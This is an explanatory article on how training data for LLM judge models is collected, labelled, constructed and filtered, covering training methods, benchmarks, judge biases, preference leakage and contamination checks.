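# Curating training data for judge models that evaluate AI outputs

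## What a judge model is and how it learns from examples

A judge model is a language model trained to evaluate what other language models write. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when they train a new model, and to pick the best of several answers to the same question. Human raters can do all of this, but they are slow and each rating costs money. Papers also call a judge model an evaluator, an autorater or an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

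A developer usually makes a judge by fine-tuning a general chat model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For a judge, these are examples of judgments. Curation means deciding which examples to include in that set.

### The judging job

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, describe a judge as a function. It takes in a rubric (the written criteria, together with an instruction about the form of the job), the question that someone put to the model under evaluation, and one or more answers. It gives back a critique, which is written reasoning, and a verdict, which is the final decision:

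(rubric, question, answers) → (critique, verdict)

The critique is optional. A developer who wants speed can instruct the judge to give the verdict alone.

The job comes in five main forms, or evaluation tasks:

- Pairwise comparison: the judge reads two answers and picks the better one.
- Single rating: the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5.
- Classification: the judge puts one answer in a class, for instance appropriate or inappropriate.
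- Verification: the judge decides whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer to check it against.
- Finding the wrong step: the judge reads a solution broken into steps and points to the error.

Papers differ slightly in which judge tasks they list. Xu and colleagues count verification with a reference and verification without one as separate tasks, and leave out classification. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes classification and describes pairwise comparison as the dominant use.

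A training example can be very short. The pairwise column below paraphrases a real one that *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) prints from its own data. The single-rating column is an invented example that uses the same question.

| | Pairwise comparison | Single rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Score both answers; the higher score wins | Rate the answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness |
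| Question | A band released two albums. How many would it have made with two more? | The same |
| Answers | First: "4". Second: "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" |
| Critique | The second answer breaks off and tells the reader nothing. The first is right, since two and two make four. | The answer stops before it reaches a number. |
| Verdict | 10 against 1, so the first answer wins | 1 |

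The older automatic method scores text by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, and it ranks this pair in the wrong order. On ROUGE-1, one such measure, the unfinished sentence scores 0.30 and the correct "4" scores zero.

### How an example trains a judge

Most projects start with a set of inputs, each with a trusted label giving the verdict the judge should reach. Xu and colleagues note that judge datasets don't usually contain correct critiques, because an answer key or a human annotator has settled the verdict and nobody has written out the reasoning. Training methods differ largely in how they get around this problem.

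Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate a stronger model, the teacher, which writes a critique and a verdict for each input. The developer discards the outputs whose verdict contradicts the label and trains the judge to reproduce the rest, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If x is the input, y⁺ an output with the right verdict, and π(y|x) the probability that the judge would write output y, then SFT increases log π(y⁺|x). A critique may run to hundreds of tokens and the verdict to one or two, so most of what the judge imitates is reasoning. The critique therefore needs to be correct too, because if the teacher reached the right verdict by a bad argument, the judge learns the bad argument. Xu and colleagues delete the critique from a fixed share of their examples, so that part of the training is on the verdict alone.

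Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a contrast: for the same input, one output y⁺ with the right verdict and one output y⁻ with the wrong verdict. These are two pieces of judging, and a reader should not confuse them with the two answers under judgment. Write π₀ for the judge as it stood before this stage of training, and let

r(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

measure how much more probable an output has become since then. DPO minimises

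−log σ(β · (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.1 in Singh and colleagues' main experiments) that scales the gap. The loss shrinks as the right output pulls ahead of the wrong one. An input on which the teacher never errs supplies no y⁻, and an input on which it always errs supplies no y⁺. Singh and colleagues had the model GPT-4o write several outputs for each input and kept only the inputs that yielded at least one of each kind.

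The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so training can make both less probable as long as the wrong one falls faster. A common fix is to add the SFT term, −log π(y⁺|x), to the loss, which helps keep the right output probable. Singh and colleagues give the two terms equal weight. This version needs the same contrasting pair as plain DPO, but the quality of the critique in y⁺ matters more because the judge now learns to imitate it directly.

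Reinforcement learning on verdicts requires a trusted label for each example but no written critique. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call it the dominant way to train judges. The judge writes several outputs for one input, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the software subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less probable. If every output in the group earns the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and the judge learns nothing from that example.

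The reward also gives every token in an output the same credit, whether it belongs to a well-chosen criterion or a filler phrase, and it ignores any reasons that human annotators wrote down. Hong and colleagues showed those reasons to a copy of the judge and used that copy as a teacher. This beat plain reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories, while plain reinforcement learning stayed competitive on objective ones such as mathematics and code. Plain reinforcement learning needs only a label, but when the verdict depends on which criterion matters most, a written reason adds information that the label lacks.

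*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes what it took to train one eight-billion-parameter model by each route (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size). SFT used about 48,000 teacher-written outputs that had passed a quality filter, and ran on a single A100 graphics processor. Reinforcement learning used about 27,000 labelled pairs and no teacher outputs, and ran on eight of the newer H100 processors. Developers often do one and then the other. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first used SFT on about 8,500 example discussions to teach a judge to write out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators, then improved the judge with reinforcement learning.

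These methods entered the field in roughly the order given here. The trained judges of 2023 learned mainly by imitation. PandaLM and Auto-J are open LLaMA models fine-tuned to compare answers. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 questions with judgments by GPT-4. Prometheus, also from 2023, let users supply a custom rubric. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites an early finding by Huang and colleagues that such judges do well in particular settings but are not general substitutes for GPT-4.

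In 2024 the training sets grew and began to mix tasks. Vu and colleagues built their Foundational Autoraters this way, and SFR-Judge learned pairwise comparison, single rating and classification together, using both SFT and DPO. Reinforcement-learned judges such as J1 and JudgeLRM followed in 2025. Xu and colleagues observe that most of these judges learned a single task from little data because reinforcement learning is expensive and somewhat brittle. For their own model family, FARE, they instead assembled 2.5 million examples across several tasks and ran repeated rounds of SFT on the judge's own outputs, keeping only those with correct verdicts.

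### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label. It can be misleading in pairwise comparison because a judge that always picks the first answer, without reading either, will be right about half the time if the order is random.

To measure consistent accuracy, researchers show the judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and count a case as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and always picking the first answer scores zero. Consistent accuracy can be much lower than plain accuracy. When Qian and colleagues tested the general chat model Llama-3.3-70B on the benchmark JudgeBench, it scored 63.1% on accuracy and 46.9% on consistent accuracy. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

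When humans have given graded scores, the natural measure of a judge's agreement with them is correlation, usually Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the judge ranks the answers exactly as the humans do and near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. A judge can be good at separating passes from fails but worse at ranking. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models matched human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as the most capable commercial models did, but their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.704 for Gemini and 0.715 for Claude Opus.

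RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the preferred answer in 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench has 620 harder pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, with problems ranging from school to olympiad level.

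RewardBench no longer separates strong models very well. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran fifteen language-model judges on 1,500 of its pairs, and all scored between 87.5% and 94.3%. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, the same judges scored from 64.0% to 93.1%.

### Why train a judge at all

A developer can simply ask a strong general model to act as judge. Why go to the trouble of training one?

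Most people first cite price as the reason to train a small judge model. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra cost Li and colleagues about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, and a developer who scores every answer during a training run may need millions. Running a small judge on one's own machines avoids that bill and much of the wait. The seven-billion-parameter JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 processors.

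Control is another reason. Zhu and colleagues worried that a company can change the model behind its service, which makes old results hard to reproduce, and that users have to send their data to an outside company. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, focus on control over the line between pass and fail. In an off-the-shelf model, that line falls wherever the maker's training happened to put it, which is rarely where a given user wants it.

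Prompted judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt (position bias), because it is longer (length bias), or because it came from their own model or a related one (self-preference). All three biases persist in recent tests. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the twelve picked the longer answer more often than the humans did, and self-preference appeared in nine of the twelve cases where a judge assessed answers from its own model family.

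Position bias can be severe in small models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them. Training a model to judge generally reduces this bias. Of six fine-tuned judges in the same study, five were 21 to 35% more consistent across the two orders than their base models, while JudgeLRM-3B was 10% less consistent. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since two annotators who saw the study's hardest pairs in opposite orders disagreed about a third of the time.

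Some of these reasons are weaker now. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy changed by less than a point depending on the position of the better answer, and by 1.7 points when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Price is also a weaker argument than it looks, because cheap general models exist. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that cost per decision varied 49-fold across eight prompted judges, with no sign that cost predicted accuracy. The third-cheapest model was the most accurate on one of the two main measures.

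How trained judges compare with the best prompted ones depends heavily on the job. Zangooei and colleagues report the result most favourable to trained judges. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model separately for each of six narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination (an invented fact). These models averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives each class equal weight, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 76.1 for GPT 5.6.

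Part of the trained judge's lead over the commercial models may come from learning to reproduce patterns in the datasets' labels. It had seen examples from the same datasets that supplied the test, while the commercial models worked from a prompt alone. One of those datasets, HaluEval, has unreliable labels. Li and colleagues manually checked 26 HaluEval answers where two strong judges had both disagreed with the label, and in 24 of them the evidence did not support the label. A user who has defined the criterion and trusts the labels would still want the judge to reproduce them.

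The order reverses on broad and difficult judging. FARE-20B, the larger of Xu and colleagues' judges, reached 64.3% consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, about five points above the model it started from but far below GPT-5's 84.9%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. Li and colleagues saw a similar split in Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score and no explanation. It beat GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench (94.0% to 92.5%) but lost on JudgeBench (71.1% to 93.1%).

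Trained judges also don't reliably beat open general models. Qian and colleagues found that a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, outscored all eight of the earlier specialised judges they tested on JudgeBench, though their own 14-billion-parameter judge beat it by seven points. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that, on custom criteria, specialised judges did worse on average than an ordinary seven-billion-parameter chat model.

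Training seems mostly to teach a judge where to draw a line and to add little to its ability to work out a hard answer, but there are exceptions. FARE-20B almost matched GPT-5 at finding wrong steps in mathematics, a task its training set covered at length. Both FARE models also did slightly better than GPT-5 at judging whether a model had used its software tools properly, a task for which Xu and colleagues had deliberately made examples. The contents of the training set therefore seem to matter a good deal.

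### What curation aims at

A curator wants accuracy, diversity and usefulness from the examples.

An example is accurate if its label and any critique it includes are right. Accuracy matters because judges do learn from the labels they are fine-tuned on. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on labels from the model gpt-oss-120b substantially raised several small judges' agreement with that model. Labels from a worse source would presumably have pulled the judges towards that source instead. How much accuracy an example needs also depends on the training method. A muddled critique with a right verdict does harm in SFT, but not in reinforcement learning, where the critique never enters the data.

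A training set is diverse if it covers the evaluation tasks, rubrics, and subjects the judge will encounter, and the models whose answers it will judge. Gaps in coverage can make a judge less reliable even if every training example is accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned without reference answers did poorly when the prompt included one, and that judges fine-tuned with references did poorly without them, a problem they called format bias.

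Usefulness is the hardest of these to judge by inspection because it depends on both the example and the judge model. An example is useful if training on it improves the judge. A correctly labelled pair that the judge already gets right on every attempt is accurate and may well add to the diversity of the set, but it changes nothing in reinforcement learning. Training on a mislabelled pair can make the judge much worse.

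## Collecting and making candidate examples

The label is harder to get than the rest of a training example. Any chat log can supply questions and any language model can answer them, but someone or something has to decide which answer is better. Sources of judge data differ mainly in who or what makes that decision.

### Labels from people

Human comparisons record what people prefer, which is what most judges are supposed to predict. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included two widely used sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in the training data for a reward model. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 examples, with human ratings of each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The preferred answer is the one with the higher weighted sum of these ratings, in which verbosity counts against an answer. For HelpSteer3, annotators compared two answers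 directly on a scale from −3 to 3. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed the pairs with a score of 0, where neither answer was better, and kept about 36,000 of 40,000.

Even trained annotators often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), language-technology researchers labeled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The two annotators who passed the study's quality rules agreed on 266 pairs, or 66.5%.

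In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge with Synthetic Data*, written for the judge developer Atla, Andrei (2024) recommends that at least 60% of the preference labels in a training set come from people. The post gives no experimental evidence for this figure, and several successful judges have used a far smaller share of human labels.

### Labels from existing datasets

Developers of chat models have published large numbers of preference pairs that they collected to train those models. A judge developer can reuse these pairs almost unchanged. Each pair becomes a pairwise example. In subjects with objectively right answers, it also yields verification examples, with the preferred answer labeled correct and the other incorrect.

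Xu and colleagues took 1.4 million of FARE's 2.5 million examples from existing datasets, some labeled by people and some by strong models. They wrote a rubric by hand for each dataset, because a preference alone does not show the judge what the annotators were looking for. They followed the original annotation instructions where these were available and otherwise wrote criteria to suit the data.

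Xu and colleagues then found three gaps in the examples they had. Few covered verification, which had only recently become important. The pairwise examples were mostly about chat and seldom about reasoning. The set also had none of the hard questions that other teams had lately published for reinforcement learning, or answers to them. They made the remaining 1.1 million or so examples to fill these gaps. In the finished set, about a third of the examples are pairwise, and all the examples of finding the wrong step come from mathematics.

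### Labels from other models

A strong model can label a million examples in the time people take to label a few thousand. The quality of its labels depends on the question it is asked. Nemotron-Super-v1.5 labelled about a million training examples for *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge that checks answers against a reference. Eleven people then made a total of 3,212 annotations on a sample and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time.

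Deciding whether an answer matches a reference is about the easiest task for a judge, and judges do much worse on open-ended questions. In a test by Awuni and colleagues, a panel of four open models from 2024 matched human annotators on 57.1% of the 266 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other. Always giving the most common label would have matched them 42.1% of the time. Newer models presumably do better, but a developer who uses a model to label chat data should still check a sample by hand. Zhu and colleagues did this for JudgeLM because they knew that GPT-4, their teacher model, had biases.

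When the teacher also writes critiques, its influence goes beyond the labels. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) first trained several judges on critiques from different teachers, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. Afterward, the judge that had learned from GPT-4o was still the least biased and the best overall. A judge first trained on labels alone was more biased than those first trained on critiques.

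### Making examples whose label is known in advance

With synthetic methods, the developer produces a worse answer on purpose, so the label is known without anyone having to judge which answer is worse.

**Injecting errors** into correct outputs works best when those outputs have a strict form. Xu and colleagues used this method for tool calls, the short structured commands that a language model uses to operate other software. They listed mistakes that models commonly make, such as a missing argument or a value of the wrong type, and wrote a program that put these mistakes into correct calls. For example, if a correct call requests a 3-day forecast for Oslo from a weather service, the altered copy might give the number of days as the word "three", which the service cannot read. The label is almost certainly right and takes no extra work, but the judge is trained only on mistakes that somebody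 thought to list.

A language model can do the same to ordinary prose. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model plant a single error in a worked solution to a question about an image, while leaving the final answer correct. The error could be a misread picture, a false inference or a copying mistake. They used the pairs of original and altered solutions only to test judges, but the method would also work for making training data.

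**Sampling and grading.** The developer takes questions with known answers, has models attempt each one many times, and marks every attempt against the answer key. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 answers per question. They used 12 generators from 6 model families, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.1, and varied the prompt and the sampling randomness. If 14 of the 20 answers to a question are right and 6 are wrong, they give 20 verification examples and as many as 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All 84 pairs concern the same question, so the count overstates their variety. A question whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no pairs.

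Checking solutions against an answer key is appealing because the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. However, the method works only for problems that have a key, and the key covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is still labeled correct.

Chance differences between right and wrong answers can also teach the judge a shortcut. If the right answers tend to be longer, a judge can score well by preferring longer answers. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues generated many branching lines of reasoning from the same question using Monte Carlo tree search, which puts more effort into promising branches. They sorted the results by length and correctness, then paired correct answers with wrong ones in all four combinations of short and long, so that length doesn't predict which answer is correct. Adding 13,000 of these pairs to 142,000 pairs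 from open datasets consistently raised the trained judges' scores. However, one of the benchmarks was their own and tests for the same length contrast.

**Altering the prompt.** Most chat questions have no answer key. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, found a way to get a worse answer without one:

1. A language model sorts real users' requests by type, and the developer keeps those that call for reasoning (20,582 in the main experiment).
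2. A model answers each request in the normal way. This becomes the better answer.
3. The same model rewrites the request so that it is closely related but means something different, and writes a good answer to the rewritten version. Set against the original request, this becomes the worse answer.
4. The judge in training writes 15 judgments on each pair. The software keeps one whose verdict matches the label and drops the pair if there is none.
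5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the kept judgments, and the improved judge goes back to step 4.

For example, if a user asks for the causes of the French Revolution, the rewritten request might ask for its consequences. The answer to the rewritten request does not address the user's question, but it is fluent and accurate, so a judge cannot reject it for clumsy writing.

The judge started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 75.4 on RewardBench. It reached 83.9 after one round of training and 88.3 after five, or 88.7 with a majority vote over 32 sampled verdicts. None of these rounds used human labels. The same starting model, trained in a similar way on HelpSteer2's 10,000 human-annotated examples, reached 85.6.

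This is good evidence that a developer can begin without human labels, but weaker evidence that synthetic labels are better than human ones. Nearly all the advantage came from RewardBench's hard chat questions, where the self-taught judge scored 84.2 against 70.0 for the judge trained on human labels. It scored lower on reasoning, 81.0 to 86.7, even though its training requests had been chosen for reasoning. On MT-Bench, which directly measures agreement with human preferences, five rounds of training raised its score only from 77.8 to 78.9. The altered prompts probably teach a judge to notice when a polished answer doesn't address the request, but help it less to find mistakes in an answer that does.

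Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also compared sources of pairs one at a time. Pairs from reasoning requests gave the best overall score (83.5), while safety, coding and school mathematics pairs each scored between 79 and 80. But safety pairs improved safety judgments most, and mathematics pairs, which the team made by sampling and grading, improved reasoning most.

**Drawing the bad answer from the stronger model.** In a carelessly built training set, the good answers come from strong models and the bad ones from weak models, so a judge can do well by recognising the strong model's style. *OffsetBias* (2024) and the work it inspired reverse this arrangement. *OffsetBias* started from a collection of judges' mistakes and identified the features that had misled them, such as concrete details in a wrong answer. Wang, Lee and colleagues used the idea for Nemotron-Cascade. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite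 each prompt to be slightly off topic, gave the rewritten prompt to the stronger of two models, and used its response as the bad answer. The good answer came from the weaker model. About 46,000 of their 82,000 pairs came from the HelpSteer sets, which leaves about 36,000 made this way.

They also tried asking a strong model for a subtly wrong answer, but this did not work. The largest version of their reward model scored 95.15 on RewardBench. The comparisons they report vary the model's size and starting point but not its data, so nobody has shown how much the reversed pairs contributed to the model's success.

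### Do constructed labels hold up?

An answer meant to be worse by construction may not be, because the rewritten request may be so close to the original that its answer serves both. Unusually, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *J-Zero*.

J-Zero is a self-training loop that uses no outside data. One model, the Challenger, invents tasks and earns reward when they are hard. Another, the Solver, learns to answer them. A reward model acts as the judge and scores the Solver's answers. The Solver eventually improves beyond what a fixed judge can assess, so the loop also produces two kinds of training pairs for the judge. In a role pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits the task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger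 assembles the results. The assembled answer counts as better than the Solver's direct answer to the whole task.

Chu and colleagues showed the pairs from every round to an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in both orders, and left out ties. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels at first, but with only about 66% later, when the tasks had become so hard that neither model answered them well. The subtask labels were mostly backwards at first, since breaking up a task helps only when the Solver can handle the parts. Claude agreed with 21.1% of them in the first round and with fewer than half until the fourth, after which agreement rose to between 70% and 80%.

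Training on both kinds of pair gave the best result, despite the bad early labels. The Solver averaged 37.6 across all benchmarks, compared with 36.6 without the role pairs, 36.0 without the subtask pairs and 34.5 with a fixed judge. The Solver writes the answers, so its scores measure the judge only indirectly. Chu and colleagues did not try holding back the subtask pairs until they became reliable, though their figures suggest this might have helped.

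The check required few resources, so any developer who makes pairs by construction can have a strong outside judge evaluate a few hundred of them before training on the rest, and repeat this whenever the generators change.

### When the teacher is related to the models it judges

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a less visible fault, in which a judge overrates a model because that model learned from data generated by the judge or a related model.

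Their experiments concern models that write answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. To measure the effect, let W be the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher, V the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher, and A the average of the two. The student's lift is

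(W − A) / A

and the leakage score is the mean lift of the two students in a comparison. If a student wins 60% of the time before its own teacher and 40% before the other, its lift is 20%.

For students trained from Mistral-7B on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score shrank as the relationship grew more distant:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
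|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect grew steadily with the share of the teacher's data in the training set, and no safe threshold appeared. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The pairing of GPT-4o with Llama showed almost no effect. Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

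A trained judge may learn to prefer its teacher's writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by training the same seven-billion-parameter model twice on the same pairs, once with verdicts and critiques from GPT-4 and once with GPT-3.5's. The judge trained with GPT-4 did slightly better on ordinary benchmarks. But on OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, it chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the other judge. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so polished bad answers misled both judges most of the time.

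Removing doubtful labels does not eliminate this bias. Liu and colleagues repeated the test using only training examples on which the two teachers had given the same verdict, so only the critiques differed. The gap between the judges narrowed from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one training set but widened from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels and critiques both contribute to the bias. The evidence is more consistent for the critiques, since GPT-4's critiques praised depth and plentiful citation, which are features of its own answers. Using a second, smaller model to help filter out doubtful labels and rewrite the critiques to focus on serious flaws reduced the bias and kept accuracy high.

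A teacher model can pass on its preferences through training data that never mentions them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary task questions and found that they picked up the teacher's preferences between demographic groups in every combination of teacher, dataset and student tested. A judge trained on a teacher's verdicts faces much the same risk, though the students in this study were not judges.

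Teacher models can favor answers from their own model family. Comparing how a judge rates its own family with how it rates others is a misleading test of this bias, because a strong family deserves to win. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers. In all four families they studied, the related judge supported those answers more than unrelated judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen had looked heavily biased and Yi unbiased under the first comparison, but they were equally biased under the second. The self-preference that Mikhailov and colleagues reported also remains after a similar correction, which subtracts the preferences of six unrelated judges.

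Judges seem to favor related models less in newer and more clear-cut settings. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, used GPT-5.4 as its judge and rescored the answers with two judges from other companies. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with the GPT-5.4 judge, and 51.2% and 55.2% with the other two.

As a precaution, a developer can record which model wrote each answer in the pool and, at least for chat and other matters of taste, choose a teacher from a model family that wrote few of them. Where an answer key sets the label, the teacher's taste cannot affect the label, but it can still influence the critique.

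### Dates, duplicates and test questions

Some checks are quick enough to run on whole datasets before anyone looks at individual examples. The first is to check the publication date. Xu and colleagues mostly chose datasets from 2024 or later because older ones contain answers from weaker models, though they also included a few from 2022 and 2023.

The next step is to remove duplicates, because public datasets borrow heavily from one another. A question that appears in three datasets counts three times in training. If one copy ends up in the developer's own held-out test set, it also makes the judge look better than it is.

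On public benchmarks, the same problem is called contamination. The usual check looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that a training question shares with a test question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which is about training models to write answers, reports a typical case. The check removed 27 of the 12,999 prompts left after deduplication, all 27 from a single source dataset. It generally also required a shared detail, such as a title or a name, to avoid discarding prompts that only had stock phrases in common.

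Overlap can be much larger. The maintainers of RewardBench told the developers of *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a family of reward models, that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might also be in the benchmark. The maintainers' script counted 5,402 matches before cleaning and 445 after. Another popular preference collection also had many matches. Retraining on the cleaned data raised the models' scores, which shows that contamination does not always inflate a result. The removed pairs may have been poor examples.

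Matching words misses paraphrased questions. It can also miss mathematics problems whose numbers have been changed, a kind of near-copy that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a thorough check, again for answer-writing models. The check looks for matching runs of 8 and 13 words, scores similarity in meaning, and passes the closest matches to Claude Opus 4.6, which decides whether each is a real leak. Before any of this, it removes text that recurs throughout a dataset. That step is especially important for judge data, because thousands of examples share the same rubric.

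Even a careful search can miss two problems. First, training and test questions can differ but still come from the same collection. FARE's training set includes pairs from the team behind When2Call, one of the benchmarks Xu and colleagues used to test it. Second, a benchmark's labels can come from the same model that taught the judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 determined the right answer for some of RewardBench's hard chat questions, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

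### An invented pool

Suppose a developer has collected 100,000 pairwise examples, 80,000 about chat and 20,000 about mathematics. In each subject 10% of the labels are wrong, so 8,000 chat examples and 2,000 mathematics examples are mislabeled, and the developer does not know which ones. The numbers are invented, and real mathematics labels would probably be cleaner than real chat labels if they came from an answer key. Starting with equal error rates makes a filter's effect easier to see, because any differences in error rate or changes in the subjects' proportions after filtering must come from the filter.

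## Filtering out wrong verdicts and faulty critiques

An accuracy filter compares two things that should agree, such as a verdict and a label, or a critique and the verdict that follows it. The developer discards the example when they conflict. The filter has no known correct answer to check against, so it misses any mistake on which the two agree.

### Matching verdicts to the label

In rejection sampling, a model writes several judgments of the same example and the developer keeps only those whose verdict matches the label. Xu and colleagues trained FARE this way:

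1. The current judge writes four outputs for every example in a large batch, at a sampling temperature of 0.9, which makes the four differ.
2. Software compares each output's verdict with the label and ignores the critique.
3. If any verdict is right, the software keeps one of the right outputs, chosen at random. If none is right, it drops the example.
4. SFT on the kept outputs updates the judge, and the new judge moves on to the next batch.

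Each batch held 50,000 examples for the smaller FARE model and 250,000 for the larger one. The judge trains on its own correct verdicts, so this loop needs no teacher model, although the smaller model was first trained on one round of filtered outputs from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a teacher and, for several kinds of data, checked its verdicts against existing labels or answer keys. Public judge datasets had critiques, but many were written by models as old as ChatGPT. For data from before October 2024, Qwen wrote new judgments, and the team kept those that matched the human labels. Public preference pairs had labels but no critiques, so Qwen wrote eight candidate judgments for each pair and rejection sampling removed the wrong ones. Qwen also judged models' answers to benchmark questions in subjects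 such as school mathematics, which had answer keys to check its verdicts against. For pairs of chat answers in contrasting styles, Qwen picked the answer that better fitted a stated style. Zhang and colleagues describe no outside check on these style verdicts.

Removing the rejection-sampled pairs from the training set made the judge considerably worse, mostly because its verdicts became less consistent. But this removed the data along with the filter, so the result doesn't show how the judge would have performed if the team had kept the same pairs and left the wrong verdicts in.

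Checking verdicts against labels can let through outputs with worthless reasoning, because a judge can guess the right verdict. On a pairwise example, a judge that guesses at random has a (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, chance of missing the label in all four attempts. In the other 15 cases, at least one verdict matches, and an output with worthless reasoning enters the training set. With eight attempts, all but 1 example in 256 would pass. Guessing succeeds less often when there are more possible verdicts. In four attempts, a judge that guesses at random matches the label at least once on 59% of ratings from 1 to 5, and on 34% of ten-step solutions with one wrong step. The four-sample rule is therefore very lax for pairwise comparison but fairly strict for finding wrong steps.

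Rejection sampling also depends on correct labels. Suppose a pair is mislabeled and the judge picks the better answer on 90% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the four will match the wrong label 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The real figure is probably lower, because samples from one model tend to resemble each other. When an attempt does match, rejection sampling keeps a wrong verdict and the argument for it. When none match, it drops the example, whether the label is wrong or the example is just hard.

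Bad reasoning behind a right verdict may matter more for some judges than for others. The critiques from Xu and colleagues' smaller judge may have contributed little to its verdicts. It averaged 69.2 on five pairwise benchmarks when told to give only a verdict, compared with 66.0 when it also wrote a critique. This may be partly because 40% of its training examples had no critique. The larger judge did need its reasoning, at least for finding wrong steps, where its score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without it.

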